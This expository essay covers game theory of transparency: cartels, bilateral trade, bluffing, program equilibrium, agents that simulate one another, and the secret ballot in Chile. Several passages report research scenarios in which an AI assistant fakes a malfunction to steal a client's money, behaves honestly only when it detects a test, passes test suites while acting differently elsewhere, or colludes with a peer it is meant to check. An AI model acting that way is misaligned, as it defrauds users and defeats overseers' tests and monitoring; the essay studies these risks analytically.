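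*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a ring of bidders who agree before an auction which of them will win. If the chosen winner tells the others its exact bid, any of them can take the contract by narrowly beating that bid. The chosen winner does better to pick its bid partly at random and keep it secret, because another member could then break the agreement and still lose.

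A coordinator can stay well informed even when the members of its group know less. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026), Sugaya and Wolitzky consider competing firms that all use one pricing service, which observes market demand and discloses whatever maximizes their joint profit. It does this by reporting low levels of demand precisely and grouping high levels together. A rule that kept the firms from seeing into one another would therefore not protect their customers if the firms all relied on the same service.

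### The case for opening the books

The plot of land always finds a buyer, but a private sale can end without a deal, and this is where hidden values do the most harm. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider one seller and one buyer whose values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, so neither knows whether a deal is worth making. Both care only about average gains, both may walk away, and no outsider contributes money. They prove that no procedure can then ensure that the item sells whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

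*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a fairly short proof of this result. People will state their true values only if lying cannot improve their terms. One way to ensure this is to have the buyer pay whatever cost the seller states, while the seller receives whatever value the buyer states. Each then collects the whole gain from the deal and has no reason to lie. But the seller receives more than the buyer pays, and the shortfall on every sale equals the whole gain. Entry fees cannot cover it, because a buyer with the lowest possible value or a seller with the highest possible cost expects to gain nothing by taking part and would refuse to pay. Any other procedure that always produced the right sales would have to leave the parties just as well off, apart from a fixed fee, and so would have the same shortfall.

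Suppose again that Ana is selling her car to Ben, and that each one's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from £0 to £12,000. The possible gain averages £2,000 per meeting, counting zero when Ben values the car less than Ana does. That is also the subsidy an outsider would have to provide.

Without a subsidy, they might go back to the two slips of paper and the midpoint price. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) worked out in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* how calculating traders would behave under this rule. In one equilibrium, Ana asks for £3,000 plus two thirds of her limit, and Ben offers £1,000 plus two thirds of his.

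Ben's side is easy to check with amounts in thousands of pounds. If he offers p, the probability that his offer is at least Ana's asking price is (p − 3)/8. When it is, her asking price is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and p, so the midpoint price averages (3p + 3)/4. If his limit is b, his expected gain is (p − 3)/8 × (b − (3p + 3)/4), which is largest when p = 2b/3 + 1. Ana's calculation mirrors his.

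Under these rules the two trade only if Ben's limit exceeds Ana's by at least £3,000, a quarter of the range. The pair with limits of £6,000 and £8,000 would write £7,000 and £6,333, so they would not trade. Seven in sixteen worthwhile sales fail this way. These are the least valuable, so the traders still realise about 84% of the possible gains, or £1,688 of the £2,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure does better on average in this example.

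Anyone who knows the two formulas can work back from Ben's £6,333 to his limit of £8,000, so once the slips are on the table both traders can see that a deal is possible. They still have to walk away, because if they had expected to keep haggling, they would have written different numbers. Ausubel and colleagues regard having to abandon a deal that both sides know is possible as a serious criticism of one-shot procedures. They also explain strikes and long lawsuits as costly ways for people to prove claims that nobody would otherwise believe. A union, for instance, has some reason to believe that an employer who sits through a strike really cannot pay more.

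Hidden quality can be worse than hidden limits, because it can stop trade entirely. Suppose a car is worth between £0 and £12,000 to its owner, depending on its condition, and 50% more to a buyer, so that every sale would be worthwhile. If buyers offer £8,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will accept. Those cars are worth an average of £4,000 to their owners and £6,000 to the buyers, who would lose £2,000 on average. Buyers would lose on average at any other price too, and Ausubel and colleagues report that no other bargaining procedure would produce any trade. If buyers could see each car's condition, every sale could go ahead, with an average gain of £3,000. This is the strongest argument for transparency in the theory of trade, because the hidden information itself causes the loss and better bargaining cannot remove it.

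Still, traders can lose less in several ways without revealing anything. If Ben's limit is certain to exceed Ana's, a fixed price between the two ranges always works, because the theorem applies only where people are unsure whether a deal is worthwhile. A fixed price works fairly well even where they are unsure. At £6,000, Ana and Ben would trade a quarter of the time, with an average gain of £6,000, and so realise 75% of the possible gains without any bluffing. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss from private information is at most half of the possible gains, provided the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

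Competition also reduces the loss. Ausubel and colleagues cite a proof that in a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of their number, so the case for making everyone's values visible is much weaker in a busy market than between two people who need each other. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants using the slips-of-paper rule captured a large part of the available gains and bid roughly as the equilibrium above predicts.

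### What exposure costs the person exposed

The gains from transparency may all go to one side. The figures below are averages over all meetings between Ana and Ben, including those that end without a sale.

| Who sees what, and who sets the price | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees; slips of paper | £844 | £844 | £1,688 |
| Neither sees; Ana makes a final offer | £1,000 | £500 | £1,500 |
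| Ana sees Ben's limit and makes a final offer | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 |
| Both see; they split the gain equally | £1,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 |

If Ana makes a final offer without knowing Ben's limit, her best price is halfway between her own limit and £12,000. If her limit is £6,000, she asks for £9,000 and loses the sale when Ben's limit is £8,000. Her ignorance costs the pair £500 on average, but it is also the only reason Ben gains anything. He gains an average of £500, called an information rent, and loses it once she can see his limit. All the worthwhile sales then go through, so a study that counted only completed deals would report an improvement even though Ben is worse off.

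Ana takes everything only because she can refuse to discuss her price. If Ben could make a counter-offer, knowing his limit would help her less. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports tests in which the better-informed of two language models ended up with less.

If the two split the gain equally, mutual visibility raises each one's average gain from £844 to £1,000. However, buyers with limits above roughly £10,200 do better when limits are hidden. A Ben with a limit of £12,000 expects to gain £3,375 from the slips, because his offer looks like that of a much less eager buyer, but only £3,000 from an equal split in the open. If disclosure were voluntary, these buyers would want to decline, but declining would mark them as keen.

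### What a bluff is worth

Poker players can calculate exactly what a bluff is worth. Suppose the pot holds 1 and a player's hand is equally likely to win or lose. She looks at her hand and may then bet 1. Her opponent, who cannot see it, either folds and gives up the pot or calls by putting in 1. If she doesn't bet, they compare hands.

If her cards are visible, her opponent folds whenever she has a winning hand and she cannot profit from a losing one, so her position is worth 0.5. Hiding her cards does not help if she bets only on winning hands, because her opponent will learn to fold whenever she bets.

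She does better by also betting on half of her losing hands. Two bets in three are then genuine. An opponent who calls wins 2 against a bluff and loses 1 against a real hand, so calling gains him nothing on average. She bets three quarters of the time and each bet is worth the pot to her, so her position is worth 0.75. Her opponent's best reply is to call half of her bets. If he called less often, she would bluff with every losing hand, and if he called more often, she would stop bluffing and profit from his calls when she held a winning hand.

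The extra 0.25 comes entirely from her opponent, so revealing the cards would transfer money without creating any. Bluffing over the price of a car is more wasteful because it also prevents sales. But in both cases, the person with the hidden information would lose if it were exposed.

The opponent would gain nothing from learning her whole strategy, including the rule about betting on half of the losing hands, since he does equally well by calling or folding. He profits only if he can see her cards or the coin toss that decides which losing hands she bets on. A program that bluffs at random can therefore be safe to publish, as long as its private inputs and random numbers stay hidden.

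Inspection will often be unreliable, and *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) shows that an unreliable lie detector may be useless. The paper assumes that the speaker commits to a reporting policy in advance and that the listener knows it. Suppose a dealer has 300 cars, of which 100 are sound, and customers buy a car if it is at least as likely to be sound as not. Without lie detection, the dealer describes all the sound cars and 100 of the bad ones as sound, and sells 200.

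If customers now have a device that catches a quarter of lies, the dealer lies about 133 bad cars. The device exposes 33 of these lies and 100 survive, so he again sells 200 cars, half of them bad, and customers are no better off than before. If the device catches half of all lies, he lies about all 200 bad cars, and 100 lies still survive. If it catches more than half, he has no more bad cars to lie about, so his sales fall and customers begin to benefit.

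The result assumes that the speaker can commit to a policy. Ederer and Min find that it still holds if the commitment is binding with a high enough probability, but if the speaker cannot commit at all, every improvement in detection helps the listener. Car dealers rarely commit to a fixed rate of lying. A software agent whose reporting rule customers can read comes closer to meeting the assumption, so a weak lie detector might be less useful against partly readable software than against people.

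### Selling an idea, and paying for one

Ana can show Ben the car and still keep it, but someone selling an idea can't do this. A buyer will not pay for an idea until he knows what it is, and once he knows, he has it for nothing. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out this problem in 1962, and it is known as Arrow's disclosure paradox.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of the paradox. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's backing and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. If she reveals any part of it, the investor can use that part without paying. So she reveals nothing and keeps 40, and the other 60 is lost. The paper also cites a study of 1,600 start-ups in which many entrepreneurs and investors never came together, partly because the entrepreneurs feared imitation. Confidentiality agreements help, but the inventor still has to discover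 any misuse and prove it in court.

The paradox has exceptions. James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in 1994 that an inventor with no legal protection can sometimes reveal everything and still get paid, because the buyer would rather pay her than have her take the idea to his competitor. This works only while few people know the idea. If every firm's agent could read the inventor's, she could not protect the idea by staying silent, and she could not threaten to take it to a competitor, who would already have it. But she would gain from being able to read the buyer's agent and confirm that it pays for what it uses. Stephenson and colleagues propose that the two agents meet inside a secure enclave, hardware whose owner is not supposed to be able to read what runs on it, and that the enclave delete the idea if they fail to agree.

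Visible returns create a related problem that economists call hold-up. A supplier can spend 6 on special tools that would save 10 on one customer's orders. Once he has bought the tools, he cannot recover the 6, and the customer, who can see the saving, demands half of it. The supplier would get back only 5 of the 6 he spent, so he never buys the tools, and the two forgo a net gain of 4. The customer would find it harder to claim a share if she could not see the saving.

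In 2001 Faruk Gul found that how much such concealment helps depends on how the parties bargain. A baker who wants to buy an oven illustrates his argument. The oven is worth 5 to her as things stand, and 15 if she first spends 6 on altering her kitchen. It is worth nothing to its owner, who names the price. If he can see the kitchen, he will charge 15 once she has altered it, so she leaves it alone and pays 5.

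Suppose he can't see the kitchen and makes only one offer. He would charge 15 if he were sure that she had altered it, and she would regret the work. But if he were sure that she hadn't, he would charge 5, and she would wish she had. In equilibrium, both have to be unpredictable. She alters the kitchen a third of the time, which leaves him indifferent between a certain 5 and a one-in-three chance of 15. He charges 5 60% of the time, which is just often enough to cover her outlay on average. She breaks even and he earns an average of 5, just as they would if he could see the kitchen. The alterations create value, but an equal amount is lost when he asks for 15 and she walks away without having altered the kitchen.

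Gul shows that this loss fades if the owner can keep making offers in quick succession. After a refusal he can't tell whether the baker has a poor kitchen or is holding out, and he soon lowers the price. As the time between offers shrinks, the baker makes the alteration almost every time, and the total gain approaches the full 9. In this example nearly all of it goes to the owner, because a baker who sometimes leaves her kitchen alone must expect to do no better by altering it. The owner therefore gains the most from the concealment, even though the kitchen is hidden from him, and would be better off refusing to see it.

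They could also solve the problem with a promise. If the owner commits to a price of 8 before the baker spends anything, she makes the alteration and gains 1, and he earns 8 instead of 5. But once the work is done, he would like to break the promise. If a program set the price, and the baker could read the program in advance and knew the owner could not replace it, she would not need to hide her kitchen.

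## Models of agents that can read or run one another

The program that sets the price of the baker's oven commits only the seller. In an open-source game, by contrast, every player submits a program or written strategy that the other players' programs can read before they act.

### Programs that read each other

The two charitable funds described earlier face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each fund does better by cleaning its own streets, whatever the other does, but each would get 40,000 units instead of 30,000 if both gave to the climate.

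In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how readable programs could solve this problem, even for players who meet only once. Suppose each fund submits a program that gives to the climate if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise cleans the streets. The texts match, so both give. If one fund changed its program, the other program would clean its streets, and the fund that made the change would get 30,000 at most. Neither fund gains by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

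Two programs that always clean the streets are also in equilibrium, and so are many unequal pairs. For example, one fund's program might always give while the other's gives 55% of the time, each only if the other's text is exactly as expected. The first fund then averages 31,000 and the second 44,500, and either would fall to 30,000 or less if it changed its program. General results called folk theorems show that commitments like these can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that the players may be unable to agree on which outcome to choose.

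Matching texts is also a fragile test, because two programs that follow the same rule fail it if their variable names differ. Critch and colleagues therefore study a program that looks for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The opponent's code can take any form, and no opponent can exploit the program, because no valid proof can show that an opponent will cooperate when it will actually defect.

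Two copies of this cautious program cooperate with each other, provided the length limit is high enough. This is surprising because the first copy needs a proof that the second will cooperate, which seems to depend on whether the second finds a proof about the first, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the copies would do, around 95% guessed that both would give up and defect.

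The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. One can see from the code that a short proof of this statement would make it true, because each copy would find the proof and cooperate. By the theorem, such a proof exists, so the copies find it and cooperate.

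The theorem's proof avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, the programs will cooperate." If the programs verified that sentence, they could also verify that they will cooperate, and that would make them cooperate. This argument proves the sentence, and the programs can find that proof.

The same logic works against a more generous program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, because finding a proof that they will defect would make them defect. Critch and colleagues see this as a warning for institutions that cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. Becoming transparent to each other could start the betrayals, so such institutions should consider adopting the cautious rule first.

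Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that when the cautious program meets the generous one, the cautious one defects and the generous one cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways. Since the cautious program never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

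*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* has language models write programs for one another to read, but nobody can yet prove comparable facts about the language models themselves. A program can do without proofs if it runs its opponent instead. A program Caspar Oesterheld designed in 2019 usually runs its opponent and copies its move, but occasionally cooperates without running it. Two such programs would otherwise run each other forever. Instead, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates unconditionally, and every program above it copies that move. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on this design.

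### Paying to run a copy

Running a copy of another agent suits neural networks better than searching for proofs about it. Kovařík and colleagues model a case in which only one player can run a copy of the other, and doing so reduces that player's payoff.

Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest. A company called Bobble offers an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI is honest, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this, so she declines, and each of them misses out on $25,000.

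Bobble then shares some of the AI's code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a closed test environment and learn what it will do. Bobble would cheat if she never paid for this test, but if she always paid, Bobble would never cheat and she would have no reason to pay. So in the equilibrium where they do business, Alice sometimes pays for the test and Bobble sometimes cheats, and neither can predict when the other will.

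Suppose the AI, Bobble, cheats with probability d. In thousands of dollars, Alice's expected gain from trusting it blindly is 25(1 − d) − 100d. If she pays 7 to test it and walks away whenever it cheats, she expects 25(1 − d) − 7. The two are equal when d is 7%. Bobble gets 25 by being honest, and 150 by cheating if Alice trusts it blindly, so it is indifferent between honesty and cheating when she trusts it blindly one time in six and tests it the other five. Compared with no deal, Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

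If the test cost only $1,000, cheating would fall to 1%, but Alice would still test five times in six, because that rate depends only on how tempting it is for Bobble to cheat. If the test cost more than $20,000, she would do better to walk away. The old equilibrium, in which the two never do business, also survives at a price of $7,000. If Alice expects Bobble to cheat at least 72% of the time, the test is not worth paying for, so she walks away even if Bobble is willing to show its code.

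### When looking does harm

Alice and Bobble both gain because only mistrust had kept them from cooperating. In other games, simulation can do damage, and Kovařík and colleagues give an example of each way this can happen.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the player who simulates the other can benefit. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10, and the first wins a dollar if the numbers match and loses a dollar if they don't. The second player comes out ahead on average as long as his choice is unpredictable, but if the first can run a copy of him to see what he will pick, she wins every time.

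The simulator can also lose. The published example is an abstract payoff table, but a choice about opening a café has the same structure. Ed decides whether to open next to Fay's café, while Fay decides whether to rent a small room or a large one. If Ed stays away, Fay earns 3 with a small room and 2 with a large one. If he opens next door, she earns 1 with a small room and 0 with a large one. Ed earns 2 next to a small café, 0 next to a large one, and 1 if he goes elsewhere. Fay does better with a small room whatever Ed does, so she rents one, and Ed opens next door and earns 2.

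Now suppose a program chooses Fay's room and Ed can run a copy of it. If Fay expects him to look, she sets the program to choose the large room. Ed sees this and goes elsewhere, so he earns 1 and she earns 2. He can lose this way even if looking is free and voluntary, because Fay is responding to his ability to look.

In what the paper calls the Joint Project game, the ability to simulate a partner leaves both sides worse off. One person invites another to start a business that would earn each of them 100. The second puts his share in an account with a four-letter password. The first could try to steal it, but there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail, so she doesn't try and the business goes ahead. If she could easily run a copy of her partner, she would learn the password and take the money. He foresees this and refuses to join, so neither earns the 100. She might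 sincerely promise not to look, but once the money was in the account she would want to break her promise. This is the clearest case in the models of a venture that depends on concealment, and it depends on hiding a single arbitrary fact, the password, rather than an intention or a value.

These results assume that simulation is perfectly reliable, that only one side can use it, and that it predicts even the other side's random choices. Kovařík and colleagues also list practical obstacles. Bobble could hand over false code, or change it after the test. It might refuse to share anything, to protect its trade secrets. If the AI could tell the test from the real job, it could behave honestly in the test and steal afterwards.

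*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) examines what happens without the assumption about random choices. Suppose that testing is free but reveals only the odds that the AI will cheat. Bobble could then set those odds at just under 20%. Alice would still come out slightly ahead by trusting the AI, so she would hire it, and Bobble would average almost $50,000. A test that reveals an agent's whole strategy, but not the outcomes of its random choices, can therefore leave nearly all the gain with the agent's owner.

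### Running a copy of a voter's agent

Vote buying has the same structure as Alice's problem with Bobble, though applying the model to it is an inference, not a published result. Suppose a vote is worth $30 to a buyer, who offers $20 in advance, and the voter dislikes voting his way as much as losing $5. If she keeps her word, he gains $10 and she gains $15. If she takes the money and votes as she pleases, he loses $20 and she gains $20. Under a secret ballot he expects to be cheated, so he makes no offer.

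Now suppose an AI agent casts her vote, and for $1 the buyer can run an exact copy of it on the same ballot paper before he pays. By the same calculation as for Alice, the voter's agent cheats only 5% of the time, and the buyer has to test only one agent in four. He makes an average profit of $8.50 per vote. The election could be receipt-free, since nobody takes home proof of how they voted, but votes would still be for sale. As the theory predicts, simulation helps both the buyer and the voter, though at everyone else's expense. An employer who threatened workers with dismissal could run the same test.

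A vote buyer can learn how a voter's agent will vote by running a copy of it only if the copy receives everything the original receives. If the voter could give her agent a last private instruction in the booth, no copy made beforehand would have it, and she could again claim to have voted either way. Having the agent vote partly at random would protect her less, because a buyer paying for thousands of votes could estimate from the odds how many he will get without knowing how each agent will vote.

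### Seeing part of a program

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program probabilities about which opponent it faces, instead of its opponent's text. At a transparency level of 0, these probabilities give no information about the opponent, at 0.5 they remove half of the uncertainty, and at 1 they identify the opponent exactly.

Such information is useless if a player can change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always do this, no fixed pair of programs can sustain an outcome that wasn't already an equilibrium without transparency. For instance, if the opponent sees only how a program performs on a list of tests, its owner can write it to pass every test and behave differently elsewhere. Knowing that a rival's agent belongs to the same model family may be just as useless if the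 rival can give it hidden instructions.

To study the case where the information does mean something, the researchers had eight programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. The eight included programs that always cooperate or always defect, as well as the cautious and generous provers. Each program cooperated if there was a high enough probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. The researchers computed the equilibria at 101 levels of transparency and also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common.

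Cooperation emerged abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14 to cooperate, or 0.07 if the information came from similarities in the programs' code rather than in their behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

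The exact thresholds probably mean little outside this setting, since they depend on the eight short programs the researchers chose. They also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as collusion because they are concerned with AI agents that are supposed to check one another, where mutual cooperation means that neither reports the other. Clara and Dan's auction raises the same concern. If they agree to bid almost nothing, each is tempted to bid a little more and take the land. Programs that could read each other would remove the temptation, because each could detect the other's plan to break the agreement before the bids went in. Members of the bidding rings described earlier hid their exact bids so that the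 others could not undercut them. They would have less need to hide their bids if each could first confirm that the others' programs would not undercut. An auctioneer who wants competition therefore has a reason to limit what the bidders' agents can learn about one another, even if they learn nothing about one another's values.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

In other cases, only one player can reveal something the others need to know, and that player has good reason to fear what they will do with it. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries that dispute a territory. The first proposes a division, and the second accepts it or goes to war. Only the second knows how strong its own army is. If the first thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little to satisfy a strong opponent, which then goes to war.

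Inspectors could verify the army's strength, but they would also learn which of two sites is the country's weak point. That knowledge would make a surprise attack worthwhile for the first country, which otherwise would not risk one because it would lose more from a mistake than it would gain from a success. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, even though it would like to prove its strength, and the unraveling that would otherwise lead to disclosure does not occur.

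Readable programs can solve this problem. The second country's program could be written to admit the inspectors only if the first country's program would respond with an acceptable division, without exploiting the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when players can make disclosure conditional in this way, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

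These outcomes include the fully efficient trade that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be impossible for people like Ana and Ben. Their theorem applies when traders can lie about their values, but here the programs can verify those values. If Ana's and Ben's programs each revealed their owner's limit only to a program that would split the gain equally, every worthwhile sale would go ahead.

The file that contains Ben's promise may also contain his limit, and Ana's agent could read both before promising anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing private facts separately from the code that governs the agent's strategy, so that the owner can show the code without the facts. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box, like the enclave proposed for inventors and investors, and report only what the agents had agreed to disclose. The agents must also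 be able to recognise each other's commitments, which may be difficult for neural networks unless their developers plan for it together.

### Threats that others can read

Readable commitments can support threats as well as promises. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a businesswoman who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a competitor unless he leaves the local market. Once he has refused, the advertisements would only cost her money, so he has some reason to doubt that she will buy them. He would have no such reason if he could read a program that would buy them automatically if he refused.

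Being able to inspect another player can put the inspector at a disadvantage. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Kovařík and colleagues find that if one driver always simulates the other, the only equilibrium is the one that favours the driver being simulated. He can set his program to drive straight, and the driver who sees this has to swerve. If both drivers can read each other, each wants to commit first, and if both commit to driving straight without looking, they crash.

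One reply is to make threats less destructive without settling who should win. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that every player does at least as well as in the original, however they would have played it. One version gives an agent a surrogate goal, an extra aim that draws threats away from what its owner values. The competitor could instruct his agent to care as much about the businesswoman burning $100 as about her spending it on hostile advertisements. She loses nothing by threatening to burn the money instead, and if his agent refuses and she carries out the threat, he is unharmed. But as Oesterheld and colleagues stress, she has to believe that his agent will react to both threats in the same way, so this protection requires some transparency.

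Another version replaces the original game with a milder one. In an example by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, two players face the payoffs in the middle column below. Each expects to dare while the other swerves, which would give him 5. The second player can also concede outright, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. He would never choose this on his own, but it produces the largest total, which the players could share. An equal split would give each player 4, but neither will accept that while hoping for 5.

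| What they choose | Original game | Milder game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Instead, they agree in advance that each will write "dare" or "swerve", and that what they write will determine what they do and who pays whom. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3 out of the 8. If both write "dare", a lottery gives a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash. Every payoff in the milder game is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve and presumably choose the same way. Neither can end up worse off than in the original game, and they never have to agree on who would have won. A clash must still do harm, because otherwise both would dare.

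The argument assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. It also requires commitments that the players can trust, but they don't always need to inspect each other to trust them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that changing a delegate's goals seems to require a close view of how the delegate decides. With the slips of paper, it is enough to check afterwards that both players did what they had agreed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a more optimistic result. If agents can see into each other well enough, each plausibly has its own incentive to adopt a strategy that avoids the worst breakdowns. Once all of them use it, every agent is guaranteed an outcome at least as good as the trade it likes least.

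None of these schemes removes the reward for making threats. The businesswoman is as likely as before to drive her competitor out of the market, and he benefits from the surrogate goal only when his agent refuses and she carries out the threat.

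## The historical record: secret ballots and closed meetings

If Schelling was right about the ballot, workers should stop voting as their landlords wish once the landlords can no longer see their votes. Many countries adopted the secret ballot in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and at least one did so in a way that lets economists test his prediction. The two best-studied changes to official meetings instead gave participants a larger audience.

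### From the open poll to the official paper

Before 1872, a British voter named his candidate aloud at the poll, and a clerk wrote the choice in a book that others could consult. Landlords influenced their tenants' votes so reliably that people predicted a county election by counting the great landowners and the tenants under each, as Lord Stanley observed in 1841 (quoted in *Land and Power*).

Paper ballots did not protect voters from pressure as long as parties printed them. An American party's ticket listed only its own candidates, often on coloured paper, and party workers could hand it to a voter and watch him carry it to the box. German voters had to get their ballots from the candidates or their agents, so a poor man in the country could often get only the squire's. In France, officials could recognise a party's ballot by its thickness, colour or size, and they told local notables,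 who were often the voter's landlord or employer, how he had voted.

The Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia introduced the secret ballot in 1856. The government printed a ballot listing every candidate, gave it out only at the polling place and had each voter mark it alone. Since everyone put the same kind of paper in the box, a watcher couldn't tell how anyone had voted. Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872. Massachusetts passed the first statewide American law in 1888, and most other states followed within a decade. France had no effective secret ballot until 1913, and Colombia first used an official ballot of the Australian kind in 1990.

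### Chile in 1958

Many permanent farm workers in Chile, called *inquilinos*, lived on their landlord's estate, often under arrangements passed from parent to child. They were better off than migrant labourers, so eviction was a serious threat. Landowners registered them to vote, taught them to sign their names so they would meet the literacy requirement, and went with them to the polls. Each party issued its own ballot, and voters had to ask for the one they wanted. A law of 31 May 1958 replaced the party ballots with a single official one.

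*Land and Power*, by the economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson, compares 246 localities in the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965. It divides the localities by their ratio of inquilinos to registered voters, with the line at 13.4%.

| Localities | Right-wing vote, 1957 | Right-wing vote, 1965 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inquilinos | 32.1% | 15.9% | 16.2 points |
| More inquilinos | 49.1% | 18.8% | 30.3 points |

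The right-wing parties were the landowners' traditional allies. Their advantage in localities with more inquilinos shrank from 17 points to 3. In Colchagua province, their share of the vote fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

In the years when Chile introduced the secret ballot, it also let voters choose among a party's candidates, banned some electoral pacts and made the Communist Party legal again. The electorate grew too, and the Christian Democrats, who appealed strongly to rural voters, rose from about 9% of the vote to 36% in the average province. Comparing the two groups of localities cancels out anything that affected both equally. But the right started with a higher share of the vote where there were more inquilinos, so it had more to lose. If it had lost the same proportion of its vote there as elsewhere, about half, it would have ended near 24%. It got 18.8%, so secrecy may account for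 less than the full 14-point difference between the two declines.

Baland and Robinson's results also weaken when they let each province follow its own trend, and the evidence from 1961, the first parliamentary election after the reform, is less clear. Still, in their main statistical model, the number of inquilinos strongly predicted the right-wing vote in 1957 and had no detectable influence on it by 1965. A general swing against the right seems unlikely to have removed that connection almost completely.

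Before the official ballot, Chilean landlords could see how their workers voted but not what they believed. A worker who favoured the left could keep his home as long as he asked for the right-wing ballot. If landlords could have read his opinions, obedience at the polls might not have been enough, and an official ballot would not have protected him. Chile is therefore good evidence about the effect of hiding an act, but we can learn little from it about people whose beliefs are visible too.

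### What a controlled vote was worth

Parties gave favours, helpful policies or seats in parliament to landowners who delivered votes. Land where dependent voters lived should therefore have cost more, and lost that extra value when voting became secret. Baland and Robinson (2011) tested this in *The Political Value of Land*, using 1,117 farm advertisements from the newspaper *El Mercurio* between August 1956 and December 1960.

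They found that the average inflation-adjusted asking price fell by 36% after the reform, from 171,000 to 109,000 pesos per hectare. Prices fell most in the provinces with the most inquilinos. From this pattern they estimated that political control accounted for 24.8% of the value of land in Chile, where inquilinos made up an average of 12.4% of the farm workforce. Their equation uses logarithms, so the fall in price is nearer 22%, but either figure is large for an asset used mainly to grow food.

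Baland and Robinson checked the estimate against the price of votes. Earlier in the century, Chilean parties had openly bought votes in the towns, and one historian puts the 1915 price at 10 to 40 pesos. After adjusting for inflation and the larger electorate, Baland and Robinson calculate that 40 pesos in 1915 was worth about 95 days' pay at a farm worker's minimum wage in 1957. A landlord could expect to use each vote at many elections. Depending on the vote price and interest rate they assume, the votes of the inquilinos on a large farm and their spouses were worth 7% to 26% of the farm's value. The main estimate is near the top of that range, although the calculation leaves out some benefits, such as influence over labour law.

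Landowners might instead have lowered their prices because they feared that a left-wing government would take their land. Baland and Robinson reply that a conservative won the presidency in 1958 and share prices rose slightly afterwards, and that Chile did not pass the law that seriously threatened large estates until 1967. The timing supports them, but buyers may have factored in the risk early, because land lasts a long time and the secret ballot itself made a left-wing government more likely. The advertisements also show asking prices, which may differ from what buyers paid.

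### Turnout and trust

The secret ballot seems to have reduced turnout in the United States. In *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, Jac Heckelman (1995) attributed a drop of about seven percentage points in elections for governor to the change. He reasoned that parties stopped paying for votes they could not check, and that some of the people they had paid then stopped voting.

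On that reading, the fall in turnout suggests that the reform worked. But people who could not read had managed well enough with party tickets, and the official ballot was harder for them to use. Many states also introduced registration rules, literacy tests or poll taxes in the same decades. Turnout figures alone can't show whether people stopped voting because they were no longer bribed or because they could not read the ballot.

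In *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (2013), Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and colleagues reported that 25% of people in a national American survey did not believe their choices stayed secret, more than a century after the secret ballot reform. These doubters' choices also seemed to depend more on social pressures.

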